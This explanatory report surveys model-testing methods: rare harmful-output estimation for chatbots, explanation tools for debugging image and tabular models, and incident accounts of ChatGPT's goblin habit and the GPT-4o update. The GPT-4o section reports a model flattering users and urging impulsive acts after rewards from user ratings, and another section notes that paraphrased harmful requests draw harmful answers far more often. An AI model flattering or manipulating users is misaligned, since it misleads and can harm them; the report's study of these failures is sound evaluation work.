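Wu and Hilton (2024), of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, studied much rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, they compared importance sampling with extrapolation from a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output.

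With importance sampling, developers test risky inputs more often than they occur in real use, then correct the estimate for the difference. Suppose one pharmacy conversation in 1,000 mentions blood thinners, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of these and never in any others. The overall failure rate is 1 in 50,000. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten that mention blood thinners and would probably show no failures. If half the sample mentions blood thinners instead, the developers will see about 100 failures. These conversations are 500 times as common in the sample as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/500. The estimate is 100 × 1/500 ÷ 10,000, which is again 1 in 50,000.

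The general formula is

P(failure) = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x) over inputs x drawn from q

Here p(x) is the probability of input x in real use, q(x) is its probability in the test, and F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Choosing q is difficult because the developers must already have some idea where the failures are. Wu and Hilton steered the search towards inputs that trigger the rare output by using the model's gradients, which measure how changing each part of an input would affect the output.

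Their other approach can estimate the failure rate without finding a single failure. A model computes a list of activations just before it chooses its output. Wu and Hilton recorded these lists for n random inputs, split each into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial lists from n runs of the model. The estimate is the share of these that would lead to the rare output. It is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

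The experiments were far simpler than testing a chatbot. The models had one, two or four layers, the inputs were random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the rare event was the model picking one particular token as its next output. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then allowed each method 65,536 runs. If the event never occurred in that many ordinary tests, that would show only that its rate was below about 1 in 22,000.

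Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. The penalty for each estimate is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. The penalty can't be calculated for an estimate of zero, which the methods often gave, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

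They remain interested in activations because searching for an input that causes a failure can be hopeless. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. But the probability of that output is easy to estimate, because the function's outputs behave as if they were chosen at random.

### From toy models to commercial ones

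Several groups extended this work in 2026. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried to improve the estimates for the same small models. They found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs, and that recombining activations tends to give estimates that are too high. Their method reaches the rare event in stages. For example, if one input in ten gets a model part of the way to the bad output, and one in ten of those gets it further, two stages cover an event with a probability of 1 in 100. The method was more accurate than recombination on two of the three models and about equal on the third. But when underestimates were penalised heavily, recombination could score better because it errs on the high side, so a team looking for catastrophic failures might prefer it despite its lower accuracy.

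Angell and colleagues estimated how often chatbots of up to about 14 billion parameters would answer a fixed request harmfully. They used importance sampling, making an unsafe copy of each model by shifting its activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then sampled answers from the copy and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it. The results matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

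They also showed that a single answer reveals little. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. Over 10,000 tries at each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. The wording of a request mattered even more. Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request about five times in a trillion. For a paraphrase with much the same meaning, the estimate was 1.5 in a thousand. The lower figure is too small to check by ordinary sampling, but the paraphrases with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers when the researchers tried them.

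Making an unsafe copy requires access to the model's parameters. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's outputs. Like Parulekar and Liu's method, it works in stages, each time keeping the prompts that produced the worst behaviour and making small changes to them. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, and after three stages 40% of the prompts cross the danger line, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 4 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. On those two commercial models, they looked only for excessively long answers.

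Eshra and colleagues stress that their probabilities are not failure rates in real use. A random procedure assembles the prompts from tokens, so the figures allow a fair comparison of two models but don't predict what customers will see. The pharmacy would need an estimate for its own customers' messages, and none of these methods has yet produced one. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues describe the field as "still in its infancy" in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026).

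### An acceptance test with a margin

Many products can tolerate fairly common failures. For these, testers need to determine whether a measured score is safely above the acceptance threshold or only there by luck. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this, adapted from factory quality control.

The team first agrees with the business side on a specification limit, such as the lowest acceptable accuracy. It then collects a test sample in which each important group of cases appears in its real proportion. Next comes bootstrapping, which shows how much the score might vary from one sample to another. A computer draws cases at random from the test results, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has a new sample of the original size. It does this 1,000 times and calculates the score each time. The middle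 95% of these scores form the confidence interval. Finally, the team calculates a capability index:

index = (mean score − limit) / (mean score − lower end of the interval)

An index above 1 means the whole interval lies above the limit. Albertini and colleagues call anything below 1 unacceptable and anything above 2 excellent.

They tried the test on two commercial products, neither of them a language model. One uses photographs to estimate the free space on the cargo decks of oil platforms, and the other detects card fraud.

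| | Cargo decks | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Estimate acceptable in at least 70% of images | At least 98% of frauds detected |
| Result | 35 of 42 images (83%) | 8,951 of 9,033 frauds (99.1%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 71.4% to 92.9% | 98.55% to 99.67% |
| Capability index | 1.12 | 1.98 |

The cargo system narrowly passed. It scored 83% against a minimum of 70%, but with only 42 images the true figure could plausibly be as low as 71%. Albertini and colleagues concluded that the company could consider using the system but should keep monitoring it.

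The fraud result is harder to interpret. Resampling all 9,033 frauds would give an interval about a third as wide as the reported one and an index above 5, so the published interval probably reflects a smaller sample. The requirement also covers only the frauds the system misses. The system raised 10,365 false alarms and 8,951 correct ones, so more than half of its alarms were wrong. That may be acceptable for catching fraud, but the index would be the same with ten times as many false alarms.

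Four practitioners who saw the results all thought the test was useful, although two of them had worked on the products. One of the other two asked whether the index adds anything when a score is far from the limit and the decision is obvious.

The test stops working for failures that must be very rare. If every case in the sample passes, every resample passes too, so the interval shrinks to a single point and the index requires dividing by zero. Kelly and colleagues had the same problem with the share of families in which a model got at least one answer right, which was 100% for most models. They switched to the Wilson interval, which gave a range of 97.3% to 100% for 136 families. The 3/n rule gives nearly the same lower limit, 97.8%.

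## Engineers with explanation tools: how faults are searched for and missed

In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) gave 18 practitioners the same hypothetical task to see how they search for the causes of a model's failures. In the task, an intern has built a model that sorts photographs of rooms into bathrooms, bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms, as part of a system to help blind people understand the spaces they live in. The intern has left, and the practitioner must decide whether the company can release the model or should improve it first.

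The practitioners saw the model's test accuracy, some photographs with its predictions, and a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model labels each kind of room as another. Balayn and colleagues had built several faults into the scenario. In the training photographs, every living room had a television and no other room did. The living rooms that the model misclassified as bedrooms all contained a sofa that looked like a bed. The photographs came from web searches, which tend to return bright professional pictures, whereas users would photograph their own homes with ordinary cameras.

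### From the confusion matrix to a guess

Most practitioners started with the confusion matrix and picked the most frequent mistakes. Two experienced practitioners started with the rarest mistakes, because they expected to learn more from the cases that were hardest for the model.

Nearly all the practitioners treated wrong answers as the main kind of failure. Only two worried about how well the model would work on users' darker, plainer photographs, although this difference was prominent in the scenario. Only six considered high-confidence mistakes, which are hard to notice once a system is in use.

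The practitioners disagreed about models that reach right answers for the wrong reasons, such as recognising a living room by its television. Some counted this as a failure, others had not realised it could happen, and a few saw no problem as long as the answers were right on photographs like those in real use. That is reasonable for a team that has such photographs, but contracts or privacy rules can make them hard to collect. Among the 14 practitioners with more computer vision experience, about three-quarters discussed looking for hidden faults only after the interviewer raised the subject.

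Experienced practitioners looked for causes by elimination, starting with the design of the network and the number of examples in each class, and examining the photographs last. One admitted to trying different network designs "dumbly at the beginning". Less experienced practitioners usually suspected the data because they knew more about data than about networks, and some wrongly assumed that better data would fix every failure.

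Those who did study the photographs made specific guesses. One thought a model might have learned to associate sinks with living rooms. Another saw an unusual style of bed in a misclassified bedroom and concluded that the training data needed more beds like it.

Only three of the 18 tested a guess before acting on it. To check whether a model recognises kitchens by their white surfaces, one of them described covering everything in the picture that isn't white and seeing if the probability of "kitchen" goes up. If it does, the training data probably needs more kitchens in other colours. The other 15 mostly changed something, retrained the model and checked the score. This takes longer, and a better score doesn't confirm the guess, because retraining changes other outputs too.

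None of the practitioners had learned a procedure for this in a course. They used heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's output, but almost none of the other debugging tools that researchers have published, mainly because they had not heard of them.

### Deciding that a model is ready

The practitioners had no precise way to weigh one kind of failure against another, so they set very different thresholds for accepting the model. One wanted accuracy above 95% because blind people would depend on the system. Others would compare the model with an existing one, or with how often people agree about the same photographs. Some would leave the decision to the client.

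Several engineers were willing to overlook mistakes that a person might also make. One checked the model's confidence and would accept it mistaking a kitchen for a dining room if it had given a 60% chance to dining room and 39% to kitchen. Another said that heat maps were no longer needed once a model reached 99.9% accuracy. A model that relies on televisions could reach that accuracy, just as the bear classifier could by relying on snow.

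### How the tools work

**SHAP** (Shapley additive explanations) divides a model's output among its input features. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its average estimate is 20%, but its estimate for a 45-year-old woman with a degree is 60%. SHAP divides the difference of 40 percentage points among her features, such as her age and education.

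This requires the model's average estimate when only some of her features are fixed and the rest vary as they do in the data. Suppose that average is 40% with only her degree fixed and 30% with only her age fixed. The credit for each feature then depends on which one is fixed first.

| Order | Credit for degree | Credit for age |
|---|---|---|
| Degree first | 40 − 20 = 20 points | 60 − 40 = 20 points |
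| Age first | 60 − 30 = 30 points | 30 − 20 = 10 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 25 points | 15 points |

The two averages add up to 40 points, so SHAP accounts for the whole difference. With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the software uses either approximations or shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

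The 25 points measure how much the degree contributed to this model's output. They don't show that a degree raises anyone's income or that the model is right to rely on it.

**Additive models** don't need a separate explanation, because engineers can read the model itself. The output is a sum:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each part f depends on a single feature x, so an engineer can plot it as a graph that shows everything the model does with that feature. But a plain additive model can't learn that a degree matters more at 45 than at 25, because the degree adds the same amount to the score at every age. This limitation reduces accuracy only slightly on many tabular datasets. The method is useless for photographs, though, because a graph for one pixel would mean nothing.

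**Heat maps** are the usual tool for images. The simplest kind shows how much the score for a class, such as "kitchen", would change if each pixel changed slightly, with the pixels that have the largest effect shown brightest. These maps tend to be noisy, so SmoothGrad makes a map for each of many copies of the image with random noise added, then averages the maps. Another method, integrated gradients, adds up each pixel's effects along a path from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the real image.

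A heat map shows which pixels influenced a model's output but not why. If it highlights a black Labrador's head, the model may be responding to the head's shape or its colour.

### A woodpecker and a cactus

For a companion study, *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 practitioners a faulty model and tools for examining it. The model recognised ten species of bird. In training, every picture of a Gila woodpecker included a cactus, and no other picture did. The training pictures of pine grosbeaks showed only red males, so the model tended to mistake the yellow females for American goldfinches. It also recognised hooded mergansers, a kind of duck, by the water around them, but this fault caused no errors because the test pictures of mergansers had water too.

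The tools included SmoothGrad heat maps and a list of the features the model relied on for each species. To make the list, the researchers had crowd workers describe what the heat maps highlighted, then counted how often each description occurred. A practitioner could see, for example, how many pictures classified as Gila woodpeckers had "cactus" as an influential feature.

Two-thirds of the practitioners found faults. They identified 3.5 on average, along with suitable repairs, and the most anyone found was seven. The repairs were more precise than those practitioners had proposed in earlier interviews with fewer explanations. For instance, five people suggested adding classes, such as separate ones for male and female pine grosbeaks.

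The two kinds of explanation helped with different faults. The list of features quickly revealed widespread problems that practitioners could recognize, such as the cactus listed as a feature of a bird. Practitioners needed individual pictures for rare errors. One goldfinch, misclassified as a pine grosbeak, looked reddish because of the photograph's brightness, which a list of features would not have shown.

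The water was much harder to find. Practitioners looked at the parts of the confusion matrix with the most errors and often forgot that the model could be relying on an irrelevant feature even for a class with high accuracy. Some noticed such a feature by chance while investigating something else, but they rarely looked for one without a hint.

Some engineers also misread the tools, assuming that whatever a heat map highlighted in a correctly classified picture must be relevant, and that different highlights in a misclassified picture must be the cause of the error. One participant saw a few images in which colour seemed to matter, decided that the model relied too much on colour in general, and then looked only for evidence that confirmed this.

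The average of 3.5 may give a somewhat too favorable impression. Later in each session, the researchers steered the conversation to four specific failures, and no group worked on the same model without the explanations for comparison. The practitioners who found one fault or none usually lacked experience with images and did not know where to begin. Three experts also found fewer than two, because they did not want to look for faults in the model's features.

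### The spike at age 38

Faults should be easier to find in tables of data than in photographs, because every column has a name. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. They planted common mistakes in US census data from 1994 and trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000. Six participants used an additive model from the InterpretML software package, and five used SHAP on a different model of about the same accuracy.

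One of the planted mistakes imitated a common way of filling in missing values. For 10% of the people with high incomes, the researchers replaced their age with 38, the average age in the data. The model learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to earn a lot, and the graph of age had a sharp spike at 38. Four of the 11 participants found the spike suspicious. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

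| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 |
| Data from 1994 may not fit the present | 10 |
| One kind of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Explanations of 20 errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, so these figures are generous. The two problems that most people noticed were also the ones they least needed the tools to find. For example, anyone can see that a 1994 salary is out of date.

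An explanation can be correct and still mislead. When two columns contain the same information about education, the model can draw on both, and each appears less important than education is overall. An engineer who ranks the columns by importance may conclude that education matters little.

Participants rated their confidence that they understood the graphs at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Several trusted the tools because they were popular and free to download. One said that SHAP, as a public tool, "must be doing something right".

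Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. The researchers showed about half the respondents false explanations, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This group had less confidence in the model but was just as willing to deploy it. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of respondents rated the model's readiness above neutral.

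Only 5.6% of respondents could accurately say what the score in an explanation of a single prediction represented, and more than half misunderstood it completely. Respondents read the additive model's graphs more accurately than SHAP's and found them less tiring. Those with more machine-learning experience read the graphs better and were less willing to deploy the model.

The study shows that most of the people who look at a graph can miss a fault that is plainly visible in it. Every participant in both parts of the study had an explanation tool, so the results don't show whether people would have noticed more or fewer problems without one.

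### Planting faults to test the heat maps

People may miss a fault because they misread the explanation or because the fault never showed up in it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues separated these two causes in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) by damaging image classifiers in known ways and comparing the heat maps.

Researchers first built a shortcut into a training set by pasting all the birds onto pictures of the sky and all the dogs onto pictures of a bamboo forest. The resulting network correctly classified 97% of pictures that contained only sky or bamboo, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Fifteen heat-map and related methods all gave weight to the background.

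To test whether the maps reveal wrong labels, the researchers switched the labels on 10% of the training pictures. They then compared the maps two models produced for the same picture, one trained with the correct label and the other with the wrong one. The maps scored between 0.73 and 0.99 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, so an engineer would have had little chance of spotting a mislabelled picture from them.

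Some methods failed an even simpler test, in which the researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output. The network's answers became useless, but several methods, including the widely used guided backpropagation, still produced much the same maps. These maps partly trace the outlines in the picture, regardless of what the upper layers have learned.

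The heat maps could also look normal when the model received the wrong kind of input. A network trained on other images sometimes produced maps for pictures of clothing that resembled those from a network trained on clothing. When the researchers ranked the pixels in each map by importance, the two rankings usually had almost nothing in common, but a person comparing the maps by eye would miss the difference.

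Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They easily rejected the models with wrong labels or random parameters because they saw wrong breeds in the answers, and they rarely mentioned the maps. For the model that relied on backgrounds, most noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but they were unsure what to do about it, and some still recommended the model. Testers who couldn't recognise the breeds might have paid more attention to the maps.

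### When nobody knows what to look for

All those tests favoured the tools in one respect, because every picture the testers saw contained the shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when an engineer doesn't know that a shortcut exists. In one experiment, a model estimated children's age group from hand X-rays. The researchers had added a hospital's tag to every training X-ray in the pre-puberty group, so the model learned to associate the tag with that group. In other experiments, the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

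To check that each model used its shortcut, they added the tag to X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups and counted how many it then moved to the pre-puberty group. They called a model faulty if more than 85% moved, and sound if fewer than 10% did for any of the three signals.

The faulty model's heat maps highlighted the tag on X-rays that had one, but on X-rays without it there was nothing to highlight. For most methods, the faulty model's maps differed from the sound model's, but an engineer has only one model and can't compare them. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, which has no clear outline to stand out on a map.

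The heat maps also gave false alarms. When the researchers ran tagged X-rays through a sound model, whose predictions did not depend on the tag, the maps often highlighted the tag anyway. An engineer could therefore spend weeks trying to remove a shortcut that the model had never learned.

Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model, then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them that the model might rely on a shortcut. Besides heat maps, the study tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user has defined, such as "hospital tag", and a tool that lists the training images that most influenced an answer. The table gives the median ratings.

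| Shown with the answers | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the tools don't work when people are unaware of the shortcut, and that even with a warning, only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model. The results in the table are slightly more favorable to heat maps. People who saw them moved from recommending the faulty model to being undecided, and still recommended the sound one. That might be enough to prompt another test, though not to stop a release.

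*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that a planted shortcut has to be strong enough for the model to learn it and still look natural, and that researchers have not thoroughly studied how to do this. A planted shortcut such as a sky behind every bird is far more obvious than most real ones, so tools may do worse outside the laboratory. The paper adds that the value of a heat map depends on which images someone chooses to inspect, and experimenters often choose the images for participants.

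Planting a shortcut in a model can help a team choose between explanation methods. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) built such a model and found that a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients reflected its behaviour better than the plain version.

### Pneumonia, asthma and the case for readable models

The best-known success of a readable model comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was among the most accurate. But a simpler, rule-based model trained on the same records included the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

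Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often, because hospitals had often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that had lowered their death rate. The researchers could not tell what else the neural network had learned, so they decided against using it on patients.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The model had the same asthma effect, but a doctor could see it and an engineer could remove it by editing only that part of the model. A held-out test set would not have exposed the fault, because asthma patients in the test set also died less often. Removing the effect might even have lowered the model's test score.

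This worked because asthma had its own column and doctors knew it makes pneumonia more dangerous. The spike at 38 also appeared in a graph of a single column, but most of the data scientists who saw it had no reason to think about how someone had filled in missing ages. In both cases, finding the fault took knowledge that was not in the model.

Practitioners describe the same dependence on experts. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies. Many relied on colleagues who knew the subject, such as doctors or credit analysts, to say which learned patterns were nonsense and which mistakes would be catastrophic. A physician whose team built models to predict deaths said they met about every three weeks to get feedback on the models.

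Interviewees also valued explanations for reasons other than debugging. One had built a model to detect faults in oil pumps. Stopping a pump is expensive, so an engineer who stops one needs to know which reading set off the alarm to justify the decision to a manager. Another interviewee usually found the top-ranked features obvious and learned more from the fifth or sixth.

The interviewees were less comfortable with the tools that explain single predictions. One of these tools, LIME, fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one around a single input. One interviewee called it "highly volatile" because its results changed with the random numbers it started from. The same interviewee got consistent results from SHAP, but a method can give the same wrong impression every time, and the interviewee would not say that consistency was good enough.

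More recent interviews suggest that daily practice has changed little. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners, most of them in Germany, and found SHAP and LIME still in use. Three of the 14 described explanations as an aid to debugging. Ten said it was hard to explain a model to people without technical training, and seven complained that there was no standard approach.

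Much of the demand for explanations therefore comes from people who need to be convinced. In the room-classifier interviews, too, most practitioners used heat maps to show clients that a model worked. A heat map that reassures a client can also reassure the engineer who made it, much as the graphs reassured many of the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues.

### Matching the tool to the fault

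Most of the experiments are four to six years old and involve image classifiers or a single table of census data. They provide little evidence about language models, for which researchers have developed other tools that read a model's internal activity. For the kinds of model tested, the evidence supports a rough division of labour.

| Tool | Faults it can expose | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
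| SHAP | A named feature with too much influence, or influence in the wrong direction, on one prediction | Errors in the data that produce a plausible result; importance split between duplicate columns |
| Additive model | Spikes, jumps and reversals in the effect of one feature, such as age or asthma | Duplicate columns; anything in photographs |
| Heat map | A visible shortcut in the image on the screen | Blur, wrong labels, and shortcuts missing from the images inspected |
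| List of features for each class | Irrelevant objects that appear in many images, such as a cactus | Rare errors and effects of lighting |
| TCAV | A visible shortcut that the engineer has already named | Blur, and anything nobody has named |

When any of these tools suggests a fault, engineers still need to test it by changing the input. For example, an engineer who sees a hospital tag light up on a heat map can paste the tag onto a few hundred other X-rays and count how many of the model's answers change. If hardly any do, the heat map was a false alarm. Heat maps are most useful for suggesting which feature to test, since the engineer has to choose one before running the test.

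Engineers can also rule out some faults in advance. Hong and colleagues interviewed the head of machine learning at an internet company, who described constraining models so that a chosen feature can move the score in only one direction. In a model that assesses students, for example, a higher grade average or law school admission test score can never count against an applicant. People who would not have followed an explanation of the whole model could understand that guarantee, and it holds for every applicant, including those nobody thought to test.

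## ChatGPT's goblins: tracing strange behaviour to its cause

OpenAI traced a strange habit of ChatGPT's by counting words in the chatbot's answers, then comparing the scores that different answers had received during training. Engineers who use a heat map or SHAP start instead from a model and one of its outputs.

ChatGPT had developed a habit of talking about goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to count those words too. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

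OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. An increase of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, but a rare word can still be rare after such an increase. For example, if 4 answers in 100,000 had mentioned goblins before the release, 11 would do so afterwards. Most people also would not object to one "little goblin" in a metaphor.

A few months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.4, and both staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures. This time the investigators found a pattern in which users were getting them. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". OpenAI created this personality with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The model was instructed to show enthusiasm for science and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

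Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in responses without Nerdy. OpenAI would have expected the mentions to be spread more evenly if the model had just picked up an internet trend.

### The reward that favoured creatures

An instruction in the prompt to use playful language explains some of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. But the mentions seemed to become more common with each new model, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was making them more likely.

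A language model first learns from a huge collection of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two later stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model responds to prompts, and a set of reward signals scores its responses for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and whether users like them. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers choose the signals and how much each one counts, but they don't directly specify the resulting behaviour.

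The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The signal that rewarded responses suited to the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs containing either word.

Suppose a user asks why a program keeps running out of memory, and the model generates two responses. One says the program never releases memory it has finished using, and the other says a little goblin is hoarding the memory. If the goblin response scores 0.8 and the plain one 0.7, training makes the model slightly more likely to mention goblins. Over thousands of such comparisons, small differences in score can lead the model to mention them habitually.

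Comparing outputs for the same task was a good precaution, because some tasks may lead to more mentions of creatures than others. The 76.2% figure is also well above the roughly 50% expected by chance. If the audit had covered 21 datasets, for example, 16 would have favoured the creatures, and a fair coin tossed 21 times lands heads at least 16 times in only about one of every 75 attempts.

The comparison doesn't show that the word itself caused the higher score, because a response with a goblin in it may be livelier overall, and the signal may have rewarded the liveliness. An engineer could test this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word, changing nothing else and scoring the response again. OpenAI's account includes no such test. Either way, the signal would have pushed the model towards mentioning goblins, so removing it was a sensible repair.

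### From one personality to the rest

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without that prompt. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with the prompt and without it. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt doubled from 200 to 400 in 10,000 responses, mentions without it might double from 3 to 6. Training adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other prompts, so a habit rewarded under one prompt can appear under others.

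OpenAI also describes a feedback loop, which arises because developers reuse some of a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward has made goblins common in those responses, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to mention them, and its next batch of responses contains more. The investigators searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

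GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. The feedback loop would produce such an increase, but this is weaker evidence than the reward comparison because OpenAI did not train a second copy of GPT-5.5 on data without creatures to see if the habit disappeared.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit from these changes, and employees who tried it in Codex immediately noticed its references to goblins. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked it to draw a unicorn out of text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

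OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids any mention of goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The instruction hides the habit without removing it, and OpenAI also published a command that lets users switch the goblins back on.

Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped after the Nerdy personality disappeared. This doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because they would have dropped whatever had made that personality mention goblins. A better check would be a later model trained without the reward and the creature-filled examples, but OpenAI published its account in April, before it could report on such a model.

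### Why no test caught it

OpenAI notes that bugs in a model usually show up as a falling test score or a jump in some training measurement, which points back to a specific change. The goblins produced neither signal. A tester who read a single response had no reason to reject it, because the fault lay in how often the creatures appeared across many responses. No specification limited that frequency, and nobody would have thought to include such a limit.

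A more general check might have worked. A team could count every word in the responses before and after an update and look at the words that had increased most, without having to think of goblins in advance. But a person would have to go through the list, which would also contain new product names, topics in the news and many legitimate mentions of frogs. Even a correct alarm can fail to lead to anything, as the first count of goblins shows.

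OpenAI learned from that count that something had changed, and it narrowed the search by splitting the mentions by personality. It then identified a likely cause by comparing the rewards. OpenAI's account does not mention anyone inspecting the model's internal workings. Traffic data and training records were enough to find the likely cause, but companies that build products on someone else's model usually have no access to the training records.

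### An update that flattered users

A year earlier, OpenAI had a more serious problem with its reward signals. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Unlike the goblins, sycophancy went against OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. But none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy.

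The model generally did well on the tests that did exist. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who chat with each model before release, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the measurements over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test may have had little chance of catching the fault. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also uses in its A/B tests. If people tend to approve of flattery, the reward makes the model more flattering, and the test then counts the higher ratings as a success.

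OpenAI's explanation changed within days. It first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In a fuller account on 2 May, it blamed a combination of changes, including the new signal and ways of making better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when developers tested it separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

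The company called this an early assessment and published nothing as specific as the comparison of goblin rewards. The diagnosis is plausible but less certain than the one for the goblins.

OpenAI repaired the model without waiting for a diagnosis. Two days after the release, it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A rollback works even if nobody knows the cause, but it discards every improvement in the update. A rollback would have helped much less with the goblins, which had built up over several models.

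The software developer Simon Willison had criticised the first statement as thin, but the second reminded him of "a good outage postmortem", except that the incident was a personality bug (Willison, 2025). In the second statement, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over worrying behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The goblins appeared about six months later, and the sycophancy tests could hardly have stopped them because they check for a different behaviour.

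### Three server bugs that looked like a worse model

A model's answers can also get worse without any change to the model. In August 2025, users began complaining about the quality of Claude's responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

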